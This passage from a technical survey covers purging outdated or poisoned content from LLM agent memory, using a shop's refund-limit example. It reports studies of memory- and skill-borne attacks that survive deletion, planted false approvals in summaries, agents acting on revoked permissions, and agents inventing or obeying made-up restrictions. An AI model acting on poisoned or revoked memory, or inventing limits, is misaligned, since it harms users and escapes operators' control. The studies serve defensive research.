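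Copies in the same store aren't independent either. If an unlisted folder holds 20 of them, the search will miss all 20, so testing more separate stores and routes matters more than planting more strings. Random strings are also a poor substitute for directives, so the operator could instead plant a harmless invented rule, such as mentioning the spring catalogue to anyone who returns a blue kettle, and search for it by meaning. The operator then has to remove the test rules and strings as well.

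No realistic number of canaries can prove an inventory complete, so it makes more sense to restrict what the agent can read. Meta (2024) similarly reports that checking access to individual assets of its own data took too much auditing at scale, even with lineage as a guide, so it moved to controlling flows as they happen. The shop could run its agent in an environment that exposes only listed folders and services, with no general shell, and log every model call. The inventory would then be roughly the list of what the environment allows. A customer or colleague could still paste the old limit into a chat, but the shop could see in the log when it arrived.

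## Withdrawing and rebuilding what depends on the old text

With an inventory and a lineage graph, the operator can list everything the agent made from the directive s: the fact f, the weekly summary r, the playbook entry p, the approval c and the log line l. The operator then decides whether the software should delete each item, redact the old words in it, rewrite it from sources that are still valid (re-derivation), or return to the moment when s arrived and run the agent again without it. Deleting takes the least work but loses the most. Deleting r, for example, also removes the summary of a week of unrelated messages. Replaying the run comes closest to the no-trace standard, but it is rarely practical for a rule that was in force for months.

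### Deleting and redacting

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* compares five responses to a request to forget. The researchers planted canaries in 50 chat histories, and the memory software stored both the messages and summaries of them. It then did nothing, removed the canary from the messages only, removed it from the messages and summarised the affected sessions again, removed it from messages and summaries alike, or replaced it everywhere with "[REDACTED]". The paper's Forgetting Residue Score measures what an attacker's questions can still recover from one tier of memory t, such as the summaries:

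FRS_t = E[AER_t(M′, c)].

Here M′ is the memory after the deletion, c is a canary, and AER_t is the rate at which the questions extract c word for word from that tier.

When the summaries held key facts, removing the canary from the messages alone left it recoverable 21% of the time with Gemma 3 12B and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. The observed rate was 0% for every response that changed the summaries, but with 50 histories the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

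Redacting and re-summarising look equally good in this test because a canary is a single string. In the shop, replacing "$500" with "[REDACTED]" would fix f, but r contains no figure to redact. Summarising the week again could change r, provided the model no longer sees s.

Redaction also fails when the old rule and something useful share a sentence. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 planted entries, some of which hid a directive inside an otherwise legitimate memory. No automatic method short of wiping the store removed those, because deleting the directive also destroyed the fact beside it. The project's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. In *MemSecBench* (2026), which covers 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software, selective repairs failed mainly because they removed harmless memories that the agent needed along with the unwanted content.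 This happened in about 30% of cases.

### Withdrawal before repair

MemoRepair, which Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026, combines deletion with rebuilding. Its graph has two kinds of link. Influence links are the arrows of a lineage graph and determine what a change affects, while semantic links join items with related meanings and only help with search. The change itself can be a deletion, a correction or a migration (a new version of a tool or interface). Lowering the refund limit is a correction with s as its root, and the repair then runs as follows:

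1. The software takes s and all its descendants out of service, so that the agent can't read any of them.
2. It gives each descendant a repair mode. It can recompute a cached result, have a model regenerate a summary or procedure, or retrain a skill that is stored in weights. If too little valid material remains, it removes the item.
3. It selects which items are worth rebuilding.
4. It rebuilds those items, starting with the ones that others need, and tests each result. An item that fails stays out of service along with everything that requires it.

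The first step leaves the agent without refund guidance during the repair, so the shop would need a fallback, such as sending every refund to a supervisor. Skipping this step roughly halved the repair time in the researchers' tests, but the agent could then read the old material throughout the repair.

No repair mode suits c or l, which have to stay as records outside the agent's ordinary search. For example, recomputing c under the June directive would change a $320 approval into a refusal.

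### Choosing what to rebuild

Rebuilding takes model calls and tests, and some items may not be worth it. MemoRepair gives each candidate i a value wᵢ and a cost cᵢ, and sets xᵢ to 1 if it will rebuild the item and to 0 otherwise. It then maximises

Σᵢ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ,

subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs the new version of item j. The constant λ is the price of one unit of cost. At λ = 0 the software attempts every repair it can, and at a high enough λ it attempts none. The researchers used 0.3, because beyond that point extra spending bought far fewer repairs.

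Suppose the operator assigns these values and costs:

| Item | Value | Cost | Net value at λ = 0.3 | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, the extracted fact | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | nothing else |
| r, the weekly summary | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | nothing else |
| p, the playbook entry | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | r |

Rebuilding f and r gives a total of 2.1, and rebuilding p as well would lower it to 1.6. The software therefore rebuilds only f and r and leaves p out of service.

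In other cases, a prerequisite is worth rebuilding even though its own net value is negative. If r took 10 units to rebuild, its net value would be −1, and a method that evaluated items one at a time would drop it. But if p were worth 4, p's net value would be 2.5, and rebuilding both would gain 1.5.

To find the best selection, the software turns the problem into a network with a source and a sink. It links the source to each item with a positive net value, and the link's capacity is that value. It links each item with a negative net value to the sink, and the link's capacity is the size of the loss. Links from items to their prerequisites have a capacity too large to cut. The software then finds the set of links with the smallest total capacity that separates the source from the sink (a minimum cut) and rebuilds the items on the source's side. In the example where r takes more work to rebuild,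 the link from r to the sink has capacity 1 and the link from the source to p has capacity 2.5, so the software cuts the first and rebuilds both items. Standard algorithms solve this exactly, but a fixed limit on the total work would in general make it a much harder knapsack problem.

### The zero and its conditions

Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six memory systems, including mem0, on records of tool use and of long tasks. After a change, the six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected artifacts in service, and MemoRepair left 0%. MemoRepair scores 0% by design, because it withdraws everything downstream of the root, which leaves no affected artifacts in service if the graph is complete. Deleting the same items also scores 0%. The comparison mainly shows that ordinary memory software doesn't carry a change through to the items that depend on it.

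MemoRepair is better judged by how much it rebuilds. After corrections, it rebuilt 45.1% of the candidates on the tool-use records and 33.1% on the long tasks. Attempting every repair rebuilt only slightly more (48.8% and 35.6%) and took between a third and three quarters more work. After deletions, MemoRepair rebuilt only 22.4% and 5.1%, because many items needed the deleted source as an input.

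The researchers also removed influence links at random, and the zero disappeared quickly:

| Links missing | Affected artifacts still in service |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

If d is the share of missing links, these figures are close to 1 − (1 − d)¹⁹, the result expected if a single chain of about 19 links connected each artifact to the root. Short chains are much safer. In the shop, only two links lead from s to p, so losing 1% of links would hide p about 2% of the time. Having several routes back to the source reduces the risk further, which is another reason to record every parent under the sound rule.

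Weak tests can also let old content back in. Checking only that a rebuilt item had the right format passed 88.6% of faulty items, and checking only that it still worked on sample tasks passed 29.8%. The combined checks passed none, although Zhao and colleagues caution that an item can pass them and still be wrong in a later situation.

### How much of the closure is wrong

The sound rule produces large closures because each memory has many sources, so the work a repair takes depends on how many memories in the closure need it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this for corrections. In 50 simulated runs, a supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, 6 of which were wrong until a later audit. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions from the facts, stored its answers, and used them to answer further questions. When an audit corrected a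 fact, only about a quarter of the stored answers derived directly or indirectly from it were wrong.

Withdrawing those answers without rebuilding them was therefore a poor policy. With gpt-5.6-luna as the assistant, runs ended with an average of 0.71 wrong answers under this policy, compared with 0.53 with no repair, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Rebuilding the whole closure reduced the average to 0.02. MemoRepair's selection rule made no difference here because every item had a value of 1 and an average cost of 1, so at λ = 0.3 the rule kept all 2,659 candidates. Operators who can't say which memories are more valuable will get little from the rule.

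A better way to save work is to record only a certificate, which Chae and colleagues define as a set of parents that is enough to guarantee the stored conclusion even if the other parents change. Suppose the shop waives supervisor sign-off if a customer is a premium member or the refund is under the limit, and the agent has noted that Alice's $320 refund needs no sign-off. If Alice is a premium member, her membership alone is a certificate, and lowering the limit doesn't affect the note. When the software recorded only a smallest certificate for each answer, it rebuilt 4.6 answers per run instead of 10.8 and ended with 0.04 errors.

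A language model that simply picked the supporting memories did almost as well. At the greatest depth it reached only half of all the descendants, but it reached at least 95% of the wrong ones at every depth. A random set of links of the same size, with the same share of true ones, reached about two thirds. The attributed rule therefore looks better for corrections than it did for secrets. However, a certificate shows only that a conclusion is still true, and the note about Alice could still mention the $500 limit. The guarantee Chae and colleagues prove also requires the software to see all the current parents when it rebuilds an answer, including those left out of the certificate, so the full record is still useful. There were no overall savings either, because the default attribution model used about 100,000 tokens per run to save some 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair.

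All these answers followed explicit logical rules with some redundancy. When the researchers tested questions that require a chain of lookups, at least 94% of the affected answers changed after an update, so little rebuilding could be skipped.

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a looser and riskier shortcut. It keeps a derived memory if it traces back to at least one trusted source. It quarantines a memory without such a source only if the memory contains a specific detail, such as a number or date, that appears in the faulty source and in no clean memory. In the shop, r would stay because it also draws on that week's other messages, and p would stay because it came from r. Even f would stay if the shift manager's April message, which repeats the $500 figure, counted as clean.

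On 150 test cases, this method corrected 85.3% of failed answers immediately, compared with 77.3% for a language model that judged what to repair. But the same failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model. When Chae and colleagues adapted the support check to their own test, it repaired none of the wrong answers, because each answer had at least one parent that the correction hadn't touched. The check suits conclusions with several independent pieces of evidence, but their test mostly used rules that combine facts.

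### Cleaning first, then summarising

An operator who chooses to regenerate r has to clean its sources first. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared cleaning hostile language before and after summarising. One agent in an online discussion was either hostile or neutral, and the others, all running gpt-4o-mini, worked from a running summary and the message they were replying to. An automatic classifier rated every summary harmless, but later messages still scored 0.140 higher for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the first agent had been hostile. Cleaning the finished summaries left a gap of 0.086 to 0.103, while cleaning each message before the software stored and summarised it reduced the gap to 0.0006 or less.

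The comparison is somewhat uneven because messages cleaned early were also clean when other agents read them directly. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 to begin with, and rewriting summaries reduced it at least as much as rewriting messages. Hostile tone is very different from a refund limit, but the same problem applies to any filter that recognises the original text and misses its paraphrase. A filter for "$500" would act on s but let r through, so it has to run before a model turns s into r.

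The software should also rebuild from original records, preferably in one pass. *MemShift* notes that programs that recompile software or refresh database views benefit from invalidation because their rebuilds are deterministic. A language model's rebuilds aren't, and repeated rewriting can do damage even when no rule has changed. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, GPT-5.4 still solved all 19 puzzles after 50 rounds of rebuilding its memory from the full set of solutions. When it updated the memory one puzzle at a time, accuracy fell to 53% by the tenth round. More recent models' scores also fell when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 dropped from a peak of 80% to 68% on a related test.

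For a revision, this is a good reason to keep the original messages in storage that the agent can't read. If the change is a deletion, those messages may themselves have to be deleted, and the operator then rebuilds from whatever else remains.

### Replaying the run

Replay avoids the need to find paraphrases. Yao and colleagues call their version execution-state unlearning. If an unwanted item arrives at step τ of a run of T steps, everything before τ is identical to what an agent that never saw the item would have produced. The software restores the state from just before τ, deletes the item from the input, and runs the later steps again. This takes

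T − τ + 1

steps, and no exact method can do with fewer in the worst case. For an item that arrives at step 90 of 100, that is 11 steps instead of 100.

The researchers compared replay with simpler methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the agent leaked a forgotten identifier in simulated tool tasks. It also shows the average difference between the agent's actions and those of a twin that never saw the item, where 0 means no difference. The last column comes from a separate test in which the agent was given a preference for avoiding one of two providers, and that preference was later revoked. The twin avoided that provider 32% of the time by chance.

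| Method | Leaked the identifier | Difference from twin | Still avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memory record | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Tell the agent to forget | 72% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Redact the source only | 94% | 0.33 | 80% |
| Redact the string everywhere and rebuild | 0% | 0.39 | 100% |
| Remove the source and its descendants | 0% | 0.22 | not tested |
| Replay | 0% | 0.00 | 32% |

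Telling the agent to forget was even less effective than the table suggests, because at least one of six follow-up questions always recovered the item. Redacting the string everywhere removed the identifier completely but had no effect on the preference, which the model had paraphrased in its notes. Redacting the excluded brand's name as well lowered the rate to 35%. Removing the descendants stopped the leaks but also removed notes that the agent's twin would have had. Replay restored those notes.

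Replay recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. Most of that saving came from ordinary caching of the unchanged beginning, which alone reduced the restart to 202 tokens.

An exact replay also needs every later input to match the twin's. That can reasonably be assumed for a file or a database query, but customers respond to what the agent tells them, and would have written something else if their refund had gone to a supervisor. Directive s arrived on 2 March, so replaying from there would mean redoing the whole spring's work. Replay is suitable when an operator misstates a limit and notices two minutes later, before the agent has acted on it.

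### When the weights remember too

Cleaning the store may not be enough if the model has also learned the content in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a loop they call backflow. The model can reproduce content held in its weights, and the memory software then stores it as new. Content left in memory can also return to the weights when someone trains the model on its conversations.

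Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, cleans memory first, so that the content isn't in the context while the weights change. It blocks the unwanted records from search and follows the graph to find what the agent derived from them. The software keeps a reference count of each artifact's remaining support and removes the artifact only when the count reaches zero. The paper's formal definition is stricter and requires removing every descendant. For a rule like the refund limit, reference counting has the same weakness as the support check, since r would remain if that week's other messages still counted as support.

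The software then trains the model to minimise

L = CE(retained examples) + λ_F T² · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀) on the examples to forget.

The first term is the usual training loss and preserves the information the model should keep. The second pulls the model's output probabilities p_θ on the unwanted examples towards those of a randomly initialised model, p_θ₀. The constant λ_F sets the strength of forgetting, and T is a temperature that smooths both sets of probabilities.

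In a test with an 8-billion-parameter medical model and 100 exam questions to forget, changing the weights and cleaning the memory together lowered accuracy on those questions from 89% to 73%. Changing only the weights lowered it to 74%, and cleaning only the memory lowered it to 86%. The combined method made it harder to tell which questions the model had seen than either part alone, but the one-point difference in accuracy between it and changing only the weights is weak evidence that backflow was a serious problem in this test. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the results show coordination in a controlled prototype but do not establish complete removal.

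MemoRepair gives clearer evidence for repairing both the model's weights and the information store. Zhao and colleagues tested a skill stored in a small add-on set of weights for ToolLLaMA-7B. Retraining the weights alone suppressed 85.7% of the content to be forgotten, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the store. Repairing the store alone reduced that share to zero but suppressed only 12.5% of the content in the weights. Doing both reduced the share of outdated actions to zero and suppressed 86.4% of the content in the weights. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't edit its weights, so it has to counter any outdated content in them with a current instruction.

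### Removing the refund routine

The agent's early-refund habit is a stored skill. Deleting the source of a skill often leaves the skill working. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites an experiment in which 80% of attacks carried by a skill continued after the poisoned records behind it were deleted. Deleting only the skill can also fail, because the agent can learn it again from the original tickets.

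*OBLIVION* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a skill returns after someone removes it from an agent's registry. In each of its 88 attack cases, old transcripts, files or memories still describe the removed skill. With no defence, the skill returned in all 88. The paper's defence erases traces of the skill from six kinds of places, including memory, files and transcripts. A guard then tracks anything the agent derives from material that the erasure missed, and checks it before the agent saves or registers a new tool. With this defence, the skill returned in 10 cases.

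That figure probably overstates how well the defence works. The guard blocked an action in about 13 of the benchmark's 160 cases and flagged another 73 while letting the action proceed. A simpler version of the guard blocked 13 cases and flagged 9, and the benchmark counts 22 attacks as stopped, so it apparently treats a flag as a success. Shan and colleagues warn that flags are not evidence of enforcement. The defence also interfered with legitimate work. On 128 harmless tasks that resemble rebuilding a skill, the pass rate fell from 84% to 74%, and a more aggressive version reduced it to 19%.

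In MemoRepair's terms, the operator has to choose the roots of the deletion. If k is the only root, the software removes k and withdraws whatever the agent wrote from it, such as a script for broken kettles. But the tickets still count as valid material, so a model that regenerates the script may put the early refund back in. If the tickets are also roots, the repair withdraws every fact and summary the agent drew from them, most of which have nothing to do with the habit. Tombstones like those OpenClaw stores for whole sessions would have the same drawback.

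The operator would do better to keep the tickets as records, exclude them from the process that writes skills, and treat the change as a correction. The software can then rebuild from a new instruction to ask what went wrong first. Each new procedure also needs a behavioural check, such as a few sample complaints in which the agent must ask a question first, because a procedure that offers refunds early can still have a valid format. The shop also has to stop scoring a quickly closed ticket as a success, or the agent could learn to offer refunds early again from June's tickets.

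## Replaced instructions that remain in memory and caches

When an operator replaces a rule, many memory systems mark the old one as invalid instead of deleting or rebuilding it, a design that Shen and colleagues call soft revocation. A shop that has changed its refund limit, for example, can still check April's refunds against the old limit, and can restore that limit if the update turns out to be a mistake. But the agent usually sees only the text of each record, so the mark does nothing unless the software checks it on every read.

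### Five memory systems and a revoked rule

Shen and colleagues measured how often agents act on revoked instructions when using the memory systems Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee (Zep runs on Graphiti's engine). They wrote nine scenarios, each with a revoked text that permits something harmful and a current policy that forbids it. In one scenario, the revoked text lets staff send personal data to outside vendors, and in another it lets a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. The researchers loaded both texts, asked an ordinary question, gave the search results to an agent and recorded whether it chose the safe or unsafe action. They ran each scenario ten times with each of nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

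None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case. When the researchers supplied the change as plain text and left the software to detect it, mem0, langmem and cognee stored both the old and new policies and recorded no revocation in any of the nine scenarios. Zep recorded six revocations but doesn't show the application which records it has revoked, so the application can't exclude them. Graphiti recorded four and does show their status, but its default search still returns revoked records.

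The researchers also wrote the two records directly, with the old one already marked, in every system except Zep, which doesn't allow it. langmem and cognee then deleted the old text, and mem0 left it out of search results by default. Only Graphiti still returned it. The researchers then reran mem0 with that default switched off, so the mem0 column below describes a setting that an operator would have to choose.

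In both these configurations, the revoked rule ranked first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The table shows how often they did so with each defence.

| Defence | Graphiti | mem0, filter off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 42.1% |
| Prompt tells the agent to disregard superseded facts | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| A check blocks actions that conflict with current policy | 19.0% | 17.2% |
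| Search leaves out records marked as revoked | 0% | 0% |

The prompt warning lowered the overall rate of unsafe actions only to 37.2%, because the agent still couldn't tell which fact was superseded. Checking the agent's chosen action left the rate at 18.1%, even though the researchers gave the checker the revoked texts, which wouldn't be available in a real deployment. Leaving marked records out of the search stopped every unsafe action. There were also none in 810 trials on the same data with mem0's own filter turned on.

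A better model isn't a dependable substitute for the filter. Rates ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both from the cheaper group, and GPT-5.5's rate was 33.3%. Agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials when the system prompt didn't mention it and in 12.9% when the prompt also forbade it. The two groups of scenarios differ in other ways, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap, but repeating the current limit in the standing instructions takes little effort.

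The ranking may not carry over to other rules. Shen and colleagues, who wrote the revoked policies themselves, suggest that these ranked first because their wording was more absolute. The March and June refund directives differ only in the figure, so either could rank first.

Showing the model the store's tag only partly prevents outdated answers. In one condition of *Knowing the Store* (2026), by the looser of its two scores, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave outdated answers in 17 of 82 cases when the text carried the tag and in 10 of 17 cases when it didn't. Adding an instruction not to use tagged records reduced the number of outdated answers in the tagged cases only from 17 to 15.

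### What the agent writes after reading the old rule

The store filter cut unsafe actions to zero in trials where the agent never wrote anything back to the store. Shen and colleagues therefore ran a further test on Graphiti. Whenever an agent took the unsafe action, they stored its decision as an ordinary record and gave a new agent a related task. With the filter on, the new agent still took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and the rate rose to 83.1% by the third task. The filter removed the revoked rule but left the record of the decision, which wasn't marked as revoked.

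When decisions instead went through Graphiti's usual extraction, it kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. The rate with the filter was then between 7.5% and 12.8%. An application that deliberately logs its agents' decisions is closer to the higher figures. In the shop, the $320 approval c is a record of this kind, and marking the directive s as revoked doesn't change it.

A second agent reading the same store isn't an independent check. When one agent had chosen the unsafe action under default search, a reviewer with its own, differently worded question chose it too in 96.3% of runs. Without the first agent's decision in the store, the reviewer still chose it in 81.7% of runs. Filtering every agent's reads from the store reduced this rate to zero. When undefended agents had tools, they invoked a dangerous one in 17.2% of runs. A rule that refused dangerous shell commands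 left that rate unchanged, while the store filter lowered it to 2.2%.

### A guard for stores without marks

For applications whose memory software gives them no usable mark, Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and the store. It first withholds any record that the store reports as revoked. It then looks for pairs of remaining records that are about the same subject but disagree, and withholds the older one. For texts x and y with sets of content words W(x) and W(y), the overlap is

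ctm(x, y) = |W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|).

Two records conflict if their overlap is at least 0.45 and they meet any of three conditions: they contain opposite words from a fixed list, they both state quantities but have none in common, or they contain different numbers of negations. If the guard can't establish which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version decided such cases by search rank. On a store without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

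Where the store exposed a mark, the guard did as well as the store filter because it reads the same field. The plain-text loading was a more informative test because marks were often missing. In the two mem0 configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 5 and 24 of 810 trials with the store filter and in none with the guard. On Zep, the guard reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315 of 810. On cognee and Graphiti, agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than with no defence (53 versus 44 on cognee, 83 versus 81 on Graphiti).

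The guard also withheld 22 of the 132 current records it saw after plain-text loading. In the shop, this could happen with "Refunds over $100 need a supervisor" and "Refunds over $1,000 need two supervisors". These rules share most of their words but no quantity, so the guard would treat them as contradictory and hide the older one, though both are in force. It would correctly withhold s once the June directive arrived. But the summary r ("small refunds do not need sign-off") shares only the word "refunds" with that directive, which is far too little for the guard to compare them.

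### Whether agents notice on their own

An agent might work out that a memory is out of date. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. One question asks whether the old fact still holds, another assumes that it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day…"), and a third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan.

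The best model, Gemini-3.1-pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly overall. It answered 80.5% of the direct questions and 63% of the practical ones correctly, but only 22% of those that assumed the old fact. Most of the separate memory systems scored below 10%, though they all used the much older GPT-4o-mini. In the best of them, LightMem, the search results included the new remark for about three quarters of the direct questions, but the old one ranked first for 88.2%. When LightMem stored new remarks, it often retrieved the old memory too, but classified only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

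Chao and colleagues' system, CUPMem, decides which old memories are obsolete when a new one arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the score on the practical questions was only 37.5%. The changes tested are harder to notice than an operator's announcement, so the results are more relevant to r and the playbook entry p than to s. Ding and colleagues point out that STALE tests whether an agent knows a value is stale, not whether it refrains from a tool call that depends on that value.

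Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, explain part of why an agent with updated memory can still act on outdated facts. A program that checks an answer usually lists the claims in it and compares each with memory. But a list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming the city. On open-ended requests, these checkers found between 6% and 38% of the outdated assumptions. Sun and He's system starts from the facts that have changed and checks whether the draft fits each one. It scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for its predecessor and 69.2% for a control with the same evidence and number of model calls. It gave no gain on a harder set of scenarios. The approach suits an operator who already knows what changed, such as the shop, which could check every draft reply about money against the $100 limit.

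Some tests compare an outdated memory with no memory at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated tasks in which the correct tool changes without notice. After the change, a program that kept every memory active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, and one with no memory in 30.9%. Their explanation is short. If a search returns the old value with probability ξ and the agent then follows it with probability η, keeping it adds at least ξη to the error rate. Memory is worse than none when

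ξη > b,

where b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct. In Shen and colleagues' two exposed configurations, ξ was 1 and η about 0.43.

TEPA stores each memory as a value under a key, such as "refund limit", and archives a memory when enough new evidence with the same key contradicts it. It succeeded in 95.0% of the same tasks. Most of the failures came in the first few tasks after a change, while the evidence built up. An operator who announces a change can avoid that delay by revoking the old value at once. However, the main simulations supplied the keys and used fixed programs instead of language models. In the shop, s and the fact f would plausibly get the key "refund limit", but r and p might not. TEPA scored 4% on questions that need several facts in a chain.

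Agents that could look up the source of a memory often didn't. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six one-line memories and let them check the sources of two before deciding. One memory prohibited a certain discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models checked that memory about one time in five and followed the outdated prohibition in 77.3% of episodes. The rate was 74.7% in both a repeat of the test and a purchasing scenario. When the researcher used one of the two checks on the outdated memory, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

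Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory barely changed which memories the models checked. An instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on an action under consideration worked much better, and raised correct decisions by 89.3 percentage points in a related test. Models allowed four checks usually found the outdated memory without help. An operator with a current model should therefore allow it several checks and tell it to start with memories that limit what it may do.

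Software can also sort records by date to put the newest at the top, but the model still reads the older ones below it. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two systems that returned the same top result for every query. The answers based on their full results still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another when the text showed no dates. How often the current rule comes first is therefore a poor measure of whether the agent will apply it.

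### Rules that appear in summaries

A summary can contain a withdrawn rule or one that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, compared the summaries that agents write for themselves at compaction with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do in each synthetic task. On new tasks, summaries stated a restriction contradicted by the ledger in 1.2% of cases with Qwen3-8B and 2.4% with gpt-oss-20b. They stated a permission contradicted by the ledger in 0.1% and 1.3% of cases, respectively. The true rates are probably higher, because the AI readers that confirmed the contradictions saw only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

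Of 42 false permissions that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that somebody had withdrawn earlier in the same session. In one task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew his approval, but the summary reported that he had approved the renaming with a condition.

To test the effect of these sentences, Chu restored the session to the moment of compaction and reran the next stage with the false permission replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, but Chu decided to pool those runs after seeing the data. A later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Removing false restrictions had no reliable effect. The planned test found no effect, and a follow-up found a small one that depended on a few tasks.

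In a separate test, Chu planted a false approval in the summary, and the agent acted on it in 53 of 142 runs. Adding the true permissions at the end of the summary reduced this only to 42 runs, while neutralising the false sentence reduced it to 1. For these small models at least, adding a correct rule wasn't enough while the incorrect one was still there. This matters for an agent that re-reads the June directive after compaction but still has a summary from May. The larger models Chu tried took no unauthorised actions after false permissions, but nearly all of those cases came from one task.

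Chu prevented most of the false restrictions by replacing "Some actions need approval" in the system prompt with a sentence saying that only the rules or the user's request create such requirements. On new tasks, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before. Chu also cites OpenAI reports of the same behaviour during training, including a case in which an agent followed restrictions its predecessor had made up.

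### Version stamps

A version stamp lets software refuse outdated text without comparing any wording. Suppose the shop numbers the March directive 1 and the June directive 2. Every artifact a carries a number v(a), the version in force when the software wrote it, and a search for current guidance returns only artifacts with

v(a) ≥ v_now.

From 1 June, v_now is 2, and the search leaves out f, r and p whatever their wording. It also leaves out the shift manager's April message, which repeats the $500 figure but isn't in the lineage graph of s. A search about the past can use version 1 instead, so the shop can still explain April's refunds.

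Google uses a related method for permissions in Zanzibar, the system that decides who may open a file in services such as Drive and Photos (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019). Copies of the permission data sit in dozens of data centres, and some lag behind. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add something to it. If a server checks an old copy of the permissions, Bob can read the new text. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

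When Charlie saves the text, Zanzibar issues a token, called a zookie, that contains the current time, and the application stores it with the text. Anyone who later opens the document triggers a check that must use permissions at least as recent as the token. In symbols,

T_removal < T_text ≤ T_check,

so the check is certain to take Bob's removal into account. Checking the very latest permissions every time would also be safe, but servers around the world would have to synchronise for each request. The "at least as recent" rule lets most checks use a nearby copy. A shop with several agents could do the same by issuing a token when the directive changes and attaching it to each new refund request. An agent whose memory was older than the token would have to refresh before deciding. With a single store, the agent can simply read the latest directive.

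Re-reading the current policy before proposing an action may prevent most errors caused by outdated copies. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents with a cached policy committed an action that the current policy forbade in 120 of 240 evaluations. When they re-read the policy first, they committed a forbidden action only once, and all 120 authorised actions went through. Adding a version check removed that last error but let only 83 of the 120 authorised actions through. Re-reading the limit is probably enough for refunds. The version check is easier to justify for a mistake the shop couldn't reverse.

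A stamp is useful only if it describes the content, and Meta (2022) gives an example of one that didn't. One of its caches held an old value with the newest version number, because the software had read the value just before an update and the number just after. A later clean-up deleted only entries with an older number, so the wrong value stayed indefinitely. An agent's memory could fail in the same way without any bug. If the software rewrites p from r on 3 June, the date suggests version 2, but the advice comes from version 1. A safer rule gives a derived artifact d the lowest number among its inputs:

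v(d) = min(v_read, v(p₁), …, v(pₖ)),

where p₁ to pₖ are its parents and v_read is the version in force when the software assembled the prompt. Using the moment of reading also covers a background job that reads s late on 31 May and stores its summary after midnight. The software should apply the same filter to the prompts from which it writes memories, because otherwise one old parent would give each new memory the number 1.

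The rule doesn't catch the old limit if a customer pastes it into a chat in July, because her message is a new source and gets the number 2. The rule also depends on someone raising the number. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies application data that changes without any message, so that a search still returns notes that depend on the old data.

Stamps can also discard too much. If all the shop's directives share one number, a new rule about delivery times invalidates everything the agent knows about refunds. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) measured a similar problem with agents that remember how to fix failed requests. When a change to one entry in a table invalidated every remembered fix that relied on that table, the share of requests that succeeded at the first attempt fell to 0% for five of seven models. The shop should number each directive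 separately. Software then needs to know which directives an artifact depends on, so the shop again has to choose between the sound and attributed lineage rules. *TRACE* (2026) combines the two approaches by removing memories whose version or validity dates rule them out and having a model look for changes that nobody linked to the memories.

### The $320 approval and other cached results

The approval c can do harm in two ways. An agent may retrieve it from memory as a precedent. Stamping it as version 1 keeps it out of searches for current guidance, while the accounts keep their copy. The approval may also sit in a semantic cache, which saves money by storing answers and reusing them for similar enough questions. A customer who asks in June for $320 back on a broken kettle could receive April's approval without any call to the model, so no agent would read the new directive. *Evaluating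 Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a cache that looks only at the question can't detect that its answer is out of date. The simplest remedy is to look up answers by both question and directive version, so that an entry from version 1 never matches a request under version 2.

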